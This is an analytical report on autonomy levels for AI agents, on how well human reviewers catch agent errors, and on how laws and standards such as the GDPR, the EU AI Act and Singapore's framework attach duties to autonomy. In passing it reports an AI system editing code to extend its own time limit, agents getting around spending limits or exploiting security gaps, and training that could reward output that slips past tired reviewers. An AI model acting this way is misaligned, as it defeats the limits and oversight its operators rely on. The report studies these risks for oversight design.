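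The refund agent can fail in this way even with a careful clerk. Suppose a fraudster takes over a customer's account and requests a refund on a real order. The clerk sees a genuine purchase, a plausible complaint and an amount within the policy, and approves the payment. The clerk does not see that someone changed the customer's bank details that morning. Moving the agent down a level would not help unless it also let the clerk see that change.

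The objection applies less well to some schemes. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens rate the automation of gathering and analysing information separately from the automation of decisions. Feng and colleagues give the user at level 2 a shared view of the agent's progress. Still, these schemes describe what the machine does or displays, and a person can see the agent's progress without understanding it.

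Manheim and Homewood want developers and deployers to document each method of supervision, along with the risks it addresses, the conditions it needs and the ways it can fail, but they do not ask anyone to abolish levels. For the clerk's approval step, the documentation could state how many refunds a clerk can check in an hour before the check becomes worthless.

### How long use affects reviewers

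*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that the agents people supervise make them worse reviewers over time. The 2025 argument against fully autonomous agents, which Mitchell and Ghosh co-wrote, recommended keeping people in control. The newer paper considers whether people can exercise that control.

An agent's user has to supervise the agent while trying to get something done. At each approval, the user should judge the proposed step as an expert would, remember what the agent has already done and foresee what might go wrong. But the agent produces text faster than anyone can read it, so users start approving steps out of habit or relying on shortcuts. Experienced programmers, for instance, may assume that code is correct because it passes its tests. As users do less of the work themselves, they also lose the skills that would help them notice mistakes.

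The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this as an irony of automation in 1983. In *Situation awareness and the future of automation*, Endsley calls a similar problem the automation conundrum: the more reliable a system is, the less likely its operators are to be able to take over when needed. A retailer that buys a more reliable refund agent could therefore end up with reviewers who are less able to take over when it fails.

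Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often treat people's approvals as a sign of success when they train or evaluate models. If tired reviewers approve whatever sounds confident and is easy to skim, training may push agents to produce more output like that, which would make errors even harder to notice. This is plausible, but they present it as a risk, not as something they have measured.

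They criticise existing level schemes, including the one in the 2025 paper, for leaving out these mental demands. For a user who becomes an "approver", judging one step in someone else's plan may be harder than carrying out the whole plan, even though the role seems lighter because the agent does most of the work.

One reply is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues answer that a search engine gives the user a document to assess, whereas an agent asks for permission to act when it is partway through a plan. They also doubt that people can adapt as fast as agents are changing. Some of their evidence about current agents is weak, such as blog posts and a Reddit thread by people who found the work tedious. Their better evidence comes from research on older kinds of automation and on AI systems that only give advice.

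### Experiments on people who supervise machines

In one experiment they cite, by Endsley and Kiris (1995), participants made navigation decisions for a car journey at five levels of automation, from none to full automation by an expert system. The system then failed. People who had worked with full automation understood the situation less well and took longer to decide by themselves. Intermediate levels, which kept participants involved in the decisions, reduced these problems.

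This result counts against abandoning levels, because the level affected how well people could take over. Onnasch and colleagues (2014) found a similar pattern when they combined 18 experiments. More automation improved routine performance and reduced workload, but people coped less well when the automation failed. This harm was most likely when automation extended beyond analysing information to choosing an action.

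The refund agent crosses that boundary when it stops summarising complaints and starts recommending amounts. The agent gains no new permission, but the clerk now has a number to agree with, so a careful retailer might ask the clerk to write down an amount before seeing the agent's. This effect on the reviewer is a reason to care about a boundary that seems unimportant when one considers only what the agent may do.

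In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such findings can guide the design of complex workplaces, and they question the predictive value of the levels. Much of the research used novices in laboratory tasks, and experts disagree about whether professionals in realistic simulations respond the same way.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested ways to make people think before they accept an AI's advice. Their 199 participants chose low-carbohydrate substitutes for ingredients in meals. Some received a recommendation with a simple explanation. Others used designs that slowed them down, for example by asking for their own answer first. The slower designs significantly reduced how often people followed wrong recommendations, but participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most. A company that chooses approval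 screens by user satisfaction may therefore choose the ones that lead to the least effective human review.

The evidence on skill loss is observational. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. They compared 795 colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with 648 done without AI in the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

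The comparison was not randomized, so differences in patients or workload between the two periods may explain part of the fall. The doctors were also doing the examinations themselves, not approving a machine's decisions. But a doctor who gets worse at finding adenomas will probably also get worse at noticing when an AI has missed one.

None of these studies tested people who supervise modern AI agents. Together they make it likely that such people will miss errors and may get worse with practice, but they do not show how many errors to expect.

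### A right answer by the wrong method

For *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), Passi and Singh studied people who evaluate agents at work. They observed a computational biology laboratory and interviewed people who build, use and study agents. Data & Society, an American research institute, published the results in July. Passi also co-wrote the paper with Mitchell and Ghosh, so the two works are not independent.

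The laboratory tested agents on ordinary research tasks. The lead researcher called one agent's result "numerically right but methodologically wrong". The agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved when a small light was on and when it was off. It should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged those results. Instead, it used one fly's data to represent the whole group. That fly happened to be close to the average, so the answer fell within the permitted margin and would have passed a check of the agent's output.

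The researchers found the error only when they reconstructed what the agent had done, which can take a lot of work. Passi and Singh describe another test in which five cooperating agents answered a question about the birthplaces of American presidents. The agents exchanged 90 messages totaling 7,230 words to reach the answer. A user checking every step would have had to read the equivalent of a research paper.

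Giving the agent detailed instructions beforehand can also prevent mistakes, but if users have to spell out the whole method, they save little work by delegating the task. Instructions may also fail. When experiments by Sakana AI's "AI Scientist" ran past a time limit, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. Such a limit contains an agent only if the agent cannot change it.

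Passi and Singh argue that people can oversee an agent effectively only if four conditions hold:

- They know what the agent can and cannot do.
- They can observe the relevant parts of its work.
- They can direct and restrict it.
- They can intervene before a mistake does much harm.

In the systems studied, builders tended to provide ways to intervene, and sometimes to restrict the agent, but paid less attention to knowledge and observation. Level schemes based on the user's role have the same bias. They specify whether someone can approve the agent's actions, take over from it or switch it off, but give less detail on whether that person can tell when to do so.

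Another of their cases suggests that better displays can help. An agent had to identify when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was in the air. The lead researcher first looked at a simple graph of the left and right legs, which should move in opposite phase when a fly walks. If they did not, something had gone wrong. A reviewer could check this in seconds without reading the agent's full record.

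An error could still go unnoticed in the graph. Some programming languages number list items from 0 and others from 1. If an agent moves data between them without correcting for this, every label can shift by one video frame while the graph still looks plausible. Fieldwork in one laboratory can show how such failures happen, but not how common they are.

### When approving and observing protect equally well

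On most scales, a person who approves actions has more control than one who only observes. That ranking can be wrong if the approver misses most errors. Manheim and Homewood suggest a simple measure that makes the comparison possible:

protection = coverage × detection × remediation.

Coverage is the share of errors the reviewer looks at, detection is the share of those the reviewer notices, and remediation is the share of the resulting harm the reviewer can prevent or repair. The following figures for the refund agent are invented. In the last two rows, nobody approves refunds, but an auditor carefully checks a fifth of them the next day.

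| Arrangement | Coverage | Detection | Remediation | Harm avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive clerk approves each refund | 100% | 60% | 100% | 60% |
| Overworked clerk approves each refund | 100% | 10% | 100% | 10% |
| Auditor checks bank transfers | 20% | 80% | 50% | 8% |
| Auditor checks store credit | 20% | 80% | 90% | 14.4% |

The attentive clerk is far better than the auditor, but the overworked clerk is only two percentage points better than an auditor of bank transfers and is worse than an auditor of store credit. The two clerks differ by 50 percentage points even though they have the same role.

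This weakens the distinction between levels 4 and 5 in Feng and colleagues' scheme, where the loss of approval at level 5 seemed to call for tighter containment. If the approver catches only one error in ten, the agent needs almost the same spending cap at level 4 as at level 5. A retailer that relaxes the cap because a clerk approves every payment would be relying on the clerk to catch errors that mostly get through.

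The approval step may still affect who is blamed. Passi and Singh warn that users can become "moral crumple zones", people who take the blame for failures they had little power to prevent.

### The case for keeping levels

Someone could accept all this evidence and still want to keep levels. An approval step gives a company a definite moment for a check and a person it can train, and a company cannot improve a review that nobody does. Safin and Balta treat levels as a way to decide where checkpoints go, who is accountable and how people find and correct errors. Passi and Singh also accept that an agent's autonomy level determines what its users can and must supervise.

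Levels also help buyers set minimum requirements. A buyer comparing twenty refund agents can ask each vendor whether its product can run at level 4, with approval for large payments, before studying any product in detail. On this view, poor review is a reason to specify how good the review must be, since dropping the levels would not make the clerk more attentive.

Mitchell and colleagues list measures that such a specification could include. Companies could limit how long a person reviews without a break, rotate staff between tasks, have people regularly do the work without AI, and choose reviewers who gain nothing from approving. Like Hsu and colleagues, Mitchell and colleagues also suggest planting known errors, as airports do when they add images of fictional threats to baggage X-rays. Under a contract, an agent might then count as level 4 only if its reviewers catch at least 60% of planted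 errors, and as level 5 otherwise.

Mitchell and colleagues point out that these tests are a form of workplace surveillance, and that managers could use the results for other purposes. Reviewers might also learn to recognise planted errors without getting better at finding real ones.

Someone who wants to abandon levels could reply that a level number adds little if a contract already sets the detection rate, the workload and the spending cap. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020), which covers defence and transport, makes the related proposal that regulation should address the changing role of people in detail instead of the "vague notion of autonomy". This reply is persuasive for an engineer who has the whole specification, but less so for a buyer who needs something shorter to make a first selection.

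### A trial that could decide between them

The two sides disagree about whether an agent's autonomy level still predicts anything once the conditions of review are known. Records of how often users approve an agent's requests cannot settle this, because a high approval rate may mean that the agent is good or that the users are careless. A retailer could find out more with a randomised trial.

The retailer would use the same refund agent throughout and assign clerks at random to four groups. Two groups would approve refunds before payment, and two would check a log afterwards and try to reverse mistakes. Within each pair, one group would handle 40 cases an hour, with regular breaks and a clear display of the important facts. The other would handle 400 cases an hour with an ordinary display. The retailer would plant the same errors in every group's cases, using simulated payments, and measure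 how much of the potential loss each group avoided.

The trial would also have to last long enough to detect a loss of skill. The Polish study compared the three months before doctors started using AI with the three months after, so six months would be a reasonable minimum. The clerks would settle some complaints without the agent at the beginning and end of the trial.

If approval prevented much more harm than later checks under both sets of conditions, the level would be informative by itself, and the retailer should keep it. If workload and display mattered a lot and the timing of the review hardly mattered, the case for dropping levels would be strong, and rules should cover working conditions instead. The existing experiments make a third result more likely, in which approval helps a great deal when clerks have time to think and hardly at all when they don't. In that case, a rule requiring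 "human approval" should also limit how many approvals one person can give per hour.

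## Whether laws and standards attach duties to levels

Many people who design autonomy levels hope that legislators and standards bodies will use them to decide which controls apply. So far, the main binding rules have not used the four to six levels common in research on AI agents. Those that tie duties to human involvement set only one or two thresholds. Scales with more levels appear mostly in voluntary documents, some of which attach no duties to the levels.

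### Decisions made solely by machines

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, has one threshold for automation, which is whether a decision is "based solely on automated processing". Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to such a decision if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. A company can still make such a decision if a contract with the person makes it necessary, if a law authorises it or if the person explicitly consents. When the company relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

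Suppose two lenders use the same agent to assess loan applications. At the first, a loan officer studies each assessment and makes the decision. At the second, the agent refuses applicants by itself. Only the second lender needs one of the three exceptions and a way for applicants to reach a person. If it has neither, it may have to compensate applicants and pay a fine.

Article 22 applies only if the decision also has a significant enough effect on the person. The online retailer's refund agent may refuse a €20 refund without human involvement, just as the second lender's agent refuses a loan, but losing €20 is unlikely to affect a customer that much.

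The EU's data protection authorities say in their guidelines that a company can't avoid the rule on "solely" automated decisions by having someone approve every decision without reading it. They require meaningful review by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. A clerk who approves four hundred cases an hour would probably not meet that standard, so the company's decisions could still count as solely automated.

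The EU's Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. The agency calculated how likely people were to repay their debts and sold the scores to lenders. It argued that the lenders made the decisions. The court held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. On most autonomy scales, a system that only supplies a score for a person to consider would be at or near the lowest level. To apply Article 22, a court has to find out how much the score influenced the lender, and the system's autonomy level does not show this.

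### Weapons that select their own targets

The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, which covers weapons with or without AI, also depends on how people and machines divide the work. Under its 2012 definition, which the Federation of American Scientists quotes, a weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it can choose and attack targets without further input from an operator.

The directive does not ban such weapons or require a "human in the loop". As CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* explains, anyone in the department who wants to develop one must either pass a very demanding review by senior officials or show that the weapon is exempt. The review happens before formal development and again before the armed forces start using the weapon.

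The next table combines the three categories with the exemptions in the 2023 edition, which DefenseScoop (2023) lists.

| Category | Who selects the targets | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | An operator | Not required |
| Operator-supervised autonomous | The weapon, while an operator can stop it | Required, except for certain defences against equipment |
| Autonomous without supervision | The weapon | Required, except for non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as jamming |

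Both boundaries affect whether a weapon needs a review. A missile that searches an area and chooses its own target needs one, but an otherwise identical missile whose target is chosen by an operator does not. A gun that defends a base by shooting down incoming rockets is exempt if an operator supervises it and can stop it, but not if it is unsupervised.

Whether a weapon needs a review depends on its target and purpose as well as its category. An operator-supervised gun can be exempt if it shoots at rockets, but not if it selects people as targets. The 2023 edition added an exemption for supervised systems that defend drones and robotic vehicles against equipment. The analyst Zachary Kallenborn told Breaking Defense that this made it easier to develop an armed robot dog.

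The review's practical effect is less clear. A department spokesperson said in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to undergo it (Human Rights Watch, 2023), and senior officials can waive it "in cases of urgent military need". Developers may have kept operators in charge of choosing targets to avoid a review, in which case the boundary had an effect even though no review took place. Or the exemptions may have covered everything the armed forces wanted to build. The 2019 statement fits both explanations and is now seven years old.

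The first boundary also has the same weakness as an approval step for refunds. A weapon can suggest targets and remain semi-autonomous as long as an operator makes the selection, even with only a few seconds to think. The directive partly addresses this by requiring both kinds of weapon to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This duty applies in every category, so the category does not determine what counts as appropriate.

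The directive does not cover systems for operations in cyberspace, according to the standards catalogue GlobalSpec. An AI agent that breaks into an enemy's computers by itself would therefore need no review under the directive, even though such an agent is much more like today's AI agents than a missile is. In June 2026, GlobalSpec still listed the edition of 25 January 2023 as the latest.

### Autonomy in the EU AI Act

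The EU AI Act mentions autonomy in its definition of an AI system, in its rules on human oversight and in its criteria for the most powerful models. It has no separate category for agents, but the European Commission says the definitions of AI systems and general-purpose models already cover them.

Article 3 of the EU AI Act defines an AI system as one designed to operate "with varying levels of autonomy" that infers from its input how to produce outputs. An introductory recital explains autonomy as some degree of independence from human involvement. In theory, a system with no independence falls outside the Act, but anything people would call an AI agent has some, so the definition does not distinguish one agent from another.

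Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems. In the current text, published as the European Commission's *Article 14*, the oversight measures must be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system safely, as far as is appropriate and proportionate.

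The Act classifies an AI system as high-risk mainly by its use. It lists sensitive uses such as recruitment, and also covers AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The table compares the refund agent with software that ranks job applicants.

| System | A person decides each case | Nobody reviews decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Refund agent | Article 14 does not apply | Article 14 does not apply |
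| Software that ranks job applicants | Article 14 applies | Article 14 applies, probably with stronger measures |

A system's use determines whether the oversight duty exists, and its autonomy affects only how much oversight is enough. The Act doesn't divide autonomy into levels, so a provider has to justify its choice of measures without a rule requiring, for example, continuous monitoring of unsupervised recruitment software. The refund agent does have one duty at any level of autonomy. Because it writes to customers, it generally has to make clear that they are dealing with an AI system.

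One oversight measure also depends on what the system is used for. When an organisation identifies people remotely by their faces or other physical features, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border work. The rule applies even to software that only suggests a match, which most autonomy scales would place near the bottom.

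Article 14 also warns about automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, particularly with systems that give people information or recommendations for their decisions. Its most explicit reference to a particular division of work between people and machines therefore concerns *less* autonomous systems. This fits the experiments on human supervision, which found that people may cope badly once a machine starts recommending what to do.

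The Act comes closest to drawing a boundary between levels in an exception for some systems used in sensitive areas. Under Article 6, a system in one of the listed areas is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk, including because it does not materially influence decisions. For example, it might only prepare files for a person to assess. Providers can't use the exception for systems that profile people, as software that ranks applicants normally does. Other systems can become subject to all the high-risk duties, including Article 14, if they go from preparing decisions to influencing them. That boundary is near the bottom of most autonomy scales, far below the point at which people stop approving actions.

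Companies probably do not have to comply with Article 14 yet. It was due to apply to sensitive uses from 2 August 2026, but the Commission proposed postponing that date to as late as December 2027. The official text of 27 July 2026 includes the changes made by the resulting law, the Digital Omnibus on AI.

### Autonomy as a reason to regulate a model

Autonomy can help to trigger duties for general-purpose models. The Act requires providers of models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattacks. It presumes that a model falls in this category if training it took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic calculations).

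The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold. Annex XIII of the Act lists the criteria, and under *Recital 111* the decision should rest on an overall assessment of factors such as training data, number of users, "level of autonomy and scalability" and access to tools. In its FAQ, the Commission adds that autonomy or tool use "can be decisive".

Suppose two developers use the same amount of computing power, somewhat below the threshold, and their models have the same number of users. One model can work for a day with a set of software tools, while the other loses track of its task after a few minutes. The Commission could designate only the first model, and its developer would then have extra duties because of the difference in autonomy.

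But the criteria set no threshold for how much autonomy is enough. They also treat autonomy as a property of the model, as AI laboratories do when they assess what a model can do alone. If a retailer adds an approval step to its refund agent, the agent operates less autonomously, but the classification of the model inside it stays the same.

### Singapore's ten risk factors

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) has written guidance specifically for agents, the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). It published version 1.5 in May and updated it in June. Compliance is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, as Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* notes. In a literature review published in July, Raji and Bashir found no other governance framework devoted to agents.

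IMDA asks organisations to consider how serious a failure would be and how likely it is. It suggests five factors for each:

- *Severity:* the tolerance for error in the field, access to sensitive data, access to external systems, the range of actions available and whether people can reverse them
- *Likelihood:* autonomy, the complexity of the task, exposure to external systems, dependence on an outside supplier and the complexity of the whole system

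Here, autonomy means how freely an agent can plan its work. An agent that follows a fixed procedure has less autonomy than one told to use its best judgement. More autonomy makes the agent less predictable and errors more likely, but IMDA gives no weights or cut-offs, so there is no point at which an organisation must add a particular measure.

IMDA also describes human involvement, using four modes adapted from the five user roles of Feng and colleagues. A person can approve every action, work alongside the agent, approve only critical steps or just observe. IMDA leaves out the consultant role, in which the person gives feedback but generally cannot take over. Its collaborative mode lets the person either take over or pause the agent to request a change, so it merges levels 2 and 3 of the original scale. The distinction between those levels changed no containment measure in the coding-agent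 example, so IMDA lost little by removing it.

The recommended measures depend mostly on the agent's actions. People should approve high-stakes actions, irreversible ones such as payments, and unusual behaviour, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as normal. If nobody is available to approve an action, the agent should by default not take it. Organisations should give each agent its own identity, linked to a responsible person or department. Users should not be able to give an agent more access than they have themselves.

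IMDA also recommends checking whether approvals still work, by recording how often reviewers reject or change an action and how long they take. These measurements usefully supplement a level that only records whether someone approves.

### Companies that choose autonomy last

Dayos, an automation company in one of IMDA's case studies, reversed the usual order of determining an agent's level and then looking up the controls. For an agent that handles its internal IT support requests, it first scored each type of request on how harmful an error would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. It then used the scores to decide how much autonomy to give the agent.

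| Tier | Share of requests | Examples | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | Password resets, requests for access | Act once the user confirms; a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks |
| 2 | 30% | Failed connections between systems | Diagnose the problem and propose a fix for an engineer to approve |
| 3 | 10% | Security changes, releases of live software | Nothing |

Dayos treats an agent's autonomy as a control measure in itself, lowering it when an error would be serious or hard to undo. This makes more sense than setting controls by autonomy alone, because the company considers what could go wrong before deciding how independently the agent should work.

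However, Dayos treats every action in the first tier as reversible, which is questionable. If an impostor obtains a new password or extra access, an administrator can cancel it but can't recover any files the impostor has copied. An audit two weeks later could come much too late. The company could keep the tier but require stronger proof of identity for password and access requests, because asking an impostor to confirm the action doesn't help.

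The pharmaceutical company MSD does attach measures to levels. It assigns its agents to five levels of "agency", based on their permitted actions, human oversight, data and other factors. Agents at the lower levels get a quick review, and those at the middle levels get an impact assessment. Agents at higher levels may need an architecture review and testing. Before MSD enables the highest levels, it wants to have software that enforces its policies while the agents run.

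That gives at most four sets of requirements for five levels, so at least one boundary changes none of the requirements that MSD describes. Several other boundaries do matter, and the levels work better than a scale of autonomy alone because they also include reach and permission. The case study gives no results showing whether the levels reduce the problems that MSD's agents cause.

The World Economic Forum's *From chatbots to personal assistants* recommends an approach similar to Dayos's. It treats autonomy and authority as two settings that an organisation should adjust to the context, the risks and its own experience.

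### American guidance on security

The US standards institute, NIST, is working on agents mainly through security and identity. In February 2026 it launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative. ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) lists its three aims as supporting industry standards, open-source protocols, and research on agent security and identity. None of these requires a scale of autonomy. For example, a payment system checking an agent's identity must verify which agent is making a request and on whose authority, whether or not a person is watching.

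The most detailed recent guidance is *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, which NIST and two US security agencies, NSA and CISA, published in October 2026. The agencies use "super intelligence" broadly, and their definition of an agent would cover the refund agent. The guidance is voluntary and mainly for organisations that train or test "highly capable" agents on long tasks with "limited human supervision". Limited supervision is therefore part of a rough threshold for using the guidance, but the agencies do not define "limited".

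Organisations that follow it should give agents only the access they need, restrict the agents' network connections to an approved list where possible, and have a quick way to stop them. They should also expect agents to frequently find and exploit security mistakes. These technical controls do not change with an agent's level of autonomy.

The follow-up to an incident depends partly on its severity, which the agencies link to the agent's actions and the damage to internal or outside systems. They plan further work on how to score severity. They also distinguish between causes. If the refund agent gets around its €100 limit without instructions to do so, that could be a "control incident". If a fraudster tricks it into paying too much, that is not a control incident, because the agent followed an adversary's instructions. An investigator would need different evidence in the two cases, even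 though the agent, its autonomy level and the amount lost are the same.

In November NIST (2026) published a draft classification of attacks on AI systems, with a focus on agents. It sorts attacks by features such as the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge. Comments are open until 18 December, so the categories may still change.

### An international scale without duties

ISO/IEC 22989, an international standard for AI terminology published in 2022, does contain a full scale. Its seven levels run from 0 to 6:

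- At level 0 an operator fully controls the system, and at level 1 the system assists the operator.
- Level 2 automates some functions while someone remains in control.
- At level 3 the system does a specific job for a sustained period, with someone ready to take over.
- Level 4 systems perform parts of their mission without outside intervention, and level 5 systems perform all of it.
- A level 6 system can change its own goals or the field in which it is meant to operate, without outside control or oversight.

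The standard reserves the word "autonomy" for level 6 and calls the levels below it forms of assistance or automation. A refund agent that works all day unsupervised would be at level 5 and not autonomous in this sense, because the retailer sets its goal. Under the EU AI Act, the same agent has some autonomy even if a clerk approves every payment.

If a retailer's contract bans "autonomous agents" and adopts the ISO definitions, the ban may cover none of the products it was meant to exclude. The retailer would do better to name the actions that require approval.

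The standard attaches no control measure to any of the scale's six boundaries. That is reasonable for a document meant to establish common terms. A regulator that borrowed the levels would have to work out the measures itself. The most obvious place for a strict rule is the boundary between levels 5 and 6, but a rule there would miss agents at lower levels that can already send money or delete files unsupervised.

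### The Cloud Security Alliance's proposal

A proposal from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association for computer security, comes closest to what supporters of autonomy levels want. *Leveling Up Autonomy in Agentic AI* (Reavis, 2026) suggests six levels and describes controls for each, but it is not a standard that a company can comply with. Although Jim Reavis is the association's chief executive, he presented the article as an invitation to discussion and was unsure whether the idea was worth developing.

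| Level | What the agent may do | Main controls | Who authorises it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Inform people, who take all actions | Checks on the quality of output and on leaks | Not specified |
| 1 | Act after a person approves each action | A technical barrier that blocks unapproved actions | Business owner |
| 2 | Carry out a plan that a person has approved | Progress monitoring, ways to pause or cancel, rollback | Manager and security team |
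| 3 | Decide within set limits and refer other cases to a person | Technical enforcement of the limits, a process for referrals, full logs | Formal review board |
| 4 | Act across a broad area while people watch for problems | Continuous monitoring, detection of unusual behaviour, kill switch | Executives |
| 5 | Set its own goals and possibly change its own behaviour | No adequate controls exist yet, so companies should not deploy it | Nobody |

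All five boundaries are decision-relevant under this proposal. Reavis's levels also add a measure separate from the user roles of Feng and colleagues, since each step from level 1 to level 4 requires approval from more senior people before deployment. He suggests more frequent reviews at higher levels too, perhaps yearly at level 1 and weekly at level 4.

The levels are not enough on their own, though. If the retailer authorised its agents by level alone, an agent that issues €20 store credits at level 4 would need an executive's permission and weekly reviews. An agent that prepares €50,000 bank transfers at level 1 would need only the business owner's permission and a yearly review, even if the clerk who approves the transfers misses most errors.

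Reavis recognises that autonomy alone does not determine risk. He suggests a table that combines each level with the types of action an agent can take. For payments, a company could require approval of each transaction at level 1, limit batch size at level 2, and restrict amounts and recipients at level 3. For agents that run code, he would consider a sandbox, limits on computing resources and output checks, whatever the agent's level.

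Moving from level 3 to level 4 could also remove a containment measure just as people stop checking the agent's decisions. At level 3, software must enforce the agent's limits, such as a maximum of $1,000 for expenses. Reavis writes that at level 4 people do not "even define narrow boundaries" and instead watch for anomalies. This is poorly suited to payments, because a monitor may notice a bank transfer only after the money has gone. Reavis questions whether any agent should have level 4 autonomy over financial transactions, but leaves the answer to each organisation. A simple fix would be to keep the payment limits at level 4 and add the monitoring.

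He is right to insist on technical enforcement, because an agent may be able to access systems it isn't permitted to use. If company policy confines a level 2 agent to test systems but its password also works on live ones, that agent could be more dangerous than a properly restricted level 3 agent.

Reavis also considers changing the level automatically. An agent might normally work at level 3 but drop to level 1 during a security incident, so that someone has to approve every action. Reducing autonomy would be a control measure, as at Dayos. But if an agent performs thousands of actions an hour, switching to individual approvals could overwhelm the reviewers, and it might be safer to stop the agent until somebody has investigated.

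He suggests that three levels might be enough instead of six: human-controlled, bounded and broad autonomy. Three would be easier to remember, but if the first group combined levels 0 to 2, it would include both agents that cannot act at all and agents that carry out a whole approved plan. These two kinds of agent need different controls, so a company would still have to record which kind it had.

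### What each text attaches duties to

The texts that define the most levels have the least legal force. Article 22 of the GDPR sets one boundary, based on human involvement, and British law on self-driving vehicles also depends on a single test. The weapons directive sets two boundaries. ISO's six boundaries trigger no duties, and the Cloud Security Alliance's five appear in a discussion paper.

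Laws probably draw few lines between levels of autonomy partly because lawmakers need conditions that officials and courts can check. Each extra line gives companies and regulators something else to dispute, and is worth drawing only if it leads to a different duty. There may also be few lines because legislators wrote most of the rules before companies used agents widely. Lawmakers could add more levels later, but Singapore's recent framework suggests that new guidance need not do so.

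The count in the table includes only thresholds for autonomy or human involvement.

| Text and status in December 2026 | Variable used | Autonomy thresholds | Measure triggered |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 (binding) | Whether a decision is solely automated, and its effect on a person | 1 | A legal exception and, in many cases, a right to human intervention |
| Directive 3000.09 (binding within the US Department of Defense) | Who selects targets, the type of target and the purpose | 2 | Senior review |
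| EU AI Act, definition (binding) | Any autonomy, together with inference from input | 1 | The Act can apply |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 (adopted, but probably not yet applicable) | Use or type of product; autonomy affects the strength of the measures | 0 | Human oversight |
| EU AI Act, Annex XIII (binding) | Overall assessment of capability, autonomy, tools, users and other factors | 0 | Model evaluation, incident reports and cybersecurity |
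| Singapore's framework (voluntary) | Ten risk factors, including autonomy | 0 | Limits on access, and approval of high-stakes or irreversible actions |
| NIST, NSA and CISA's practices (voluntary) | High capability, long tasks and limited supervision | 1, undefined | Ten practices for preventing and handling incidents |
| ISO/IEC 22989 (voluntary terminology) | Degree of outside control | 6 | None |
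| Cloud Security Alliance's levels (proposal) | Human involvement and breadth of authority | 5 | Technical controls, authorisation and reviews |

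## Whether levels predict how agents are supervised and how they fail

Laws and standards attach few duties to autonomy levels. A level could still help a company if it predicted how closely people supervise an agent or how the agent is likely to fail. Usage data, ratings of real products and the incidents of 2026 offer a way to check.

### How people supervise agents

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) examines how much freedom people give to agents that run on its model Claude. It uses two sources. The first is a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from other companies' software. A tool call is a single request by the model to use a tool, for instance to run a program or send an email. Anthropic could not link these calls into sessions, so it judged each one separately. The second source is Claude Code, where Anthropic could follow whole sessions but saw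 mostly software engineering.

Privacy rules kept the researchers from inspecting the data by hand, so Claude scored each call from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy, and judged whether a person was involved. Anthropic set no fixed criteria for the scores, so they can be used to compare actions but not to assign an agent to a level.

By default, Claude Code asks its user to approve each action. Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval about 20% of the time, while those with 750 sessions did so more than 40% of the time. Experienced users also interrupted more turns, a turn being the work Claude does between the user's message and the moment it stops. Users with around 10 sessions interrupted 5% of turns, and more experienced users about 9%.

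Anthropic concludes that as people gain experience, they go from checking each action beforehand to letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but the interruptions are weak evidence for it. The Decoder reads the same figures as showing that experienced users don't intervene much more often than beginners. Only 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or a correction, and another 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. If the 32% share holds for experienced users, they supply context or corrections in about 3% of turns. The study does not measure how many serious errors experienced users miss.

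The users who reached 750 sessions may also have been more willing than others to skip approvals even when they were new. The approval figures cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by the time of publication was a keen user who had averaged about five a day.

In the sample of tool calls, people were involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks but 67% on complex ones. One likely reason is that approving every step becomes impractical when there are many. Overall, 73% of calls appeared to have a person involved in some way. The true share is probably lower, because Claude sometimes detected a person who wasn't there.

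Only 0.8% of the actions appeared to be irreversible, such as an email to a customer, but that is still about 8,000 actions in this sample alone. The percentage also depends on Anthropic's choice to count individual actions. If one coding agent edits a file 500 times and another agent makes one bank transfer, the count is 500 reversible actions and one irreversible action.

### Risky actions with little autonomy

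Anthropic grouped similar tool calls and averaged their autonomy and risk scores. In some groups at the extremes, the two scores diverge widely, so autonomy can be a poor guide to risk.

| Group of actions | Risk | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Moving containers of reactive chemicals in a laboratory | 4.8 | 2.9 |
| Showing patients' medical records to people who request them | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 2.2 | 7.7 |
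| Sending reminders about meetings | 1.7 | 7.6 |
| Checking whether computer systems are working | 1.1 | 8.0 |

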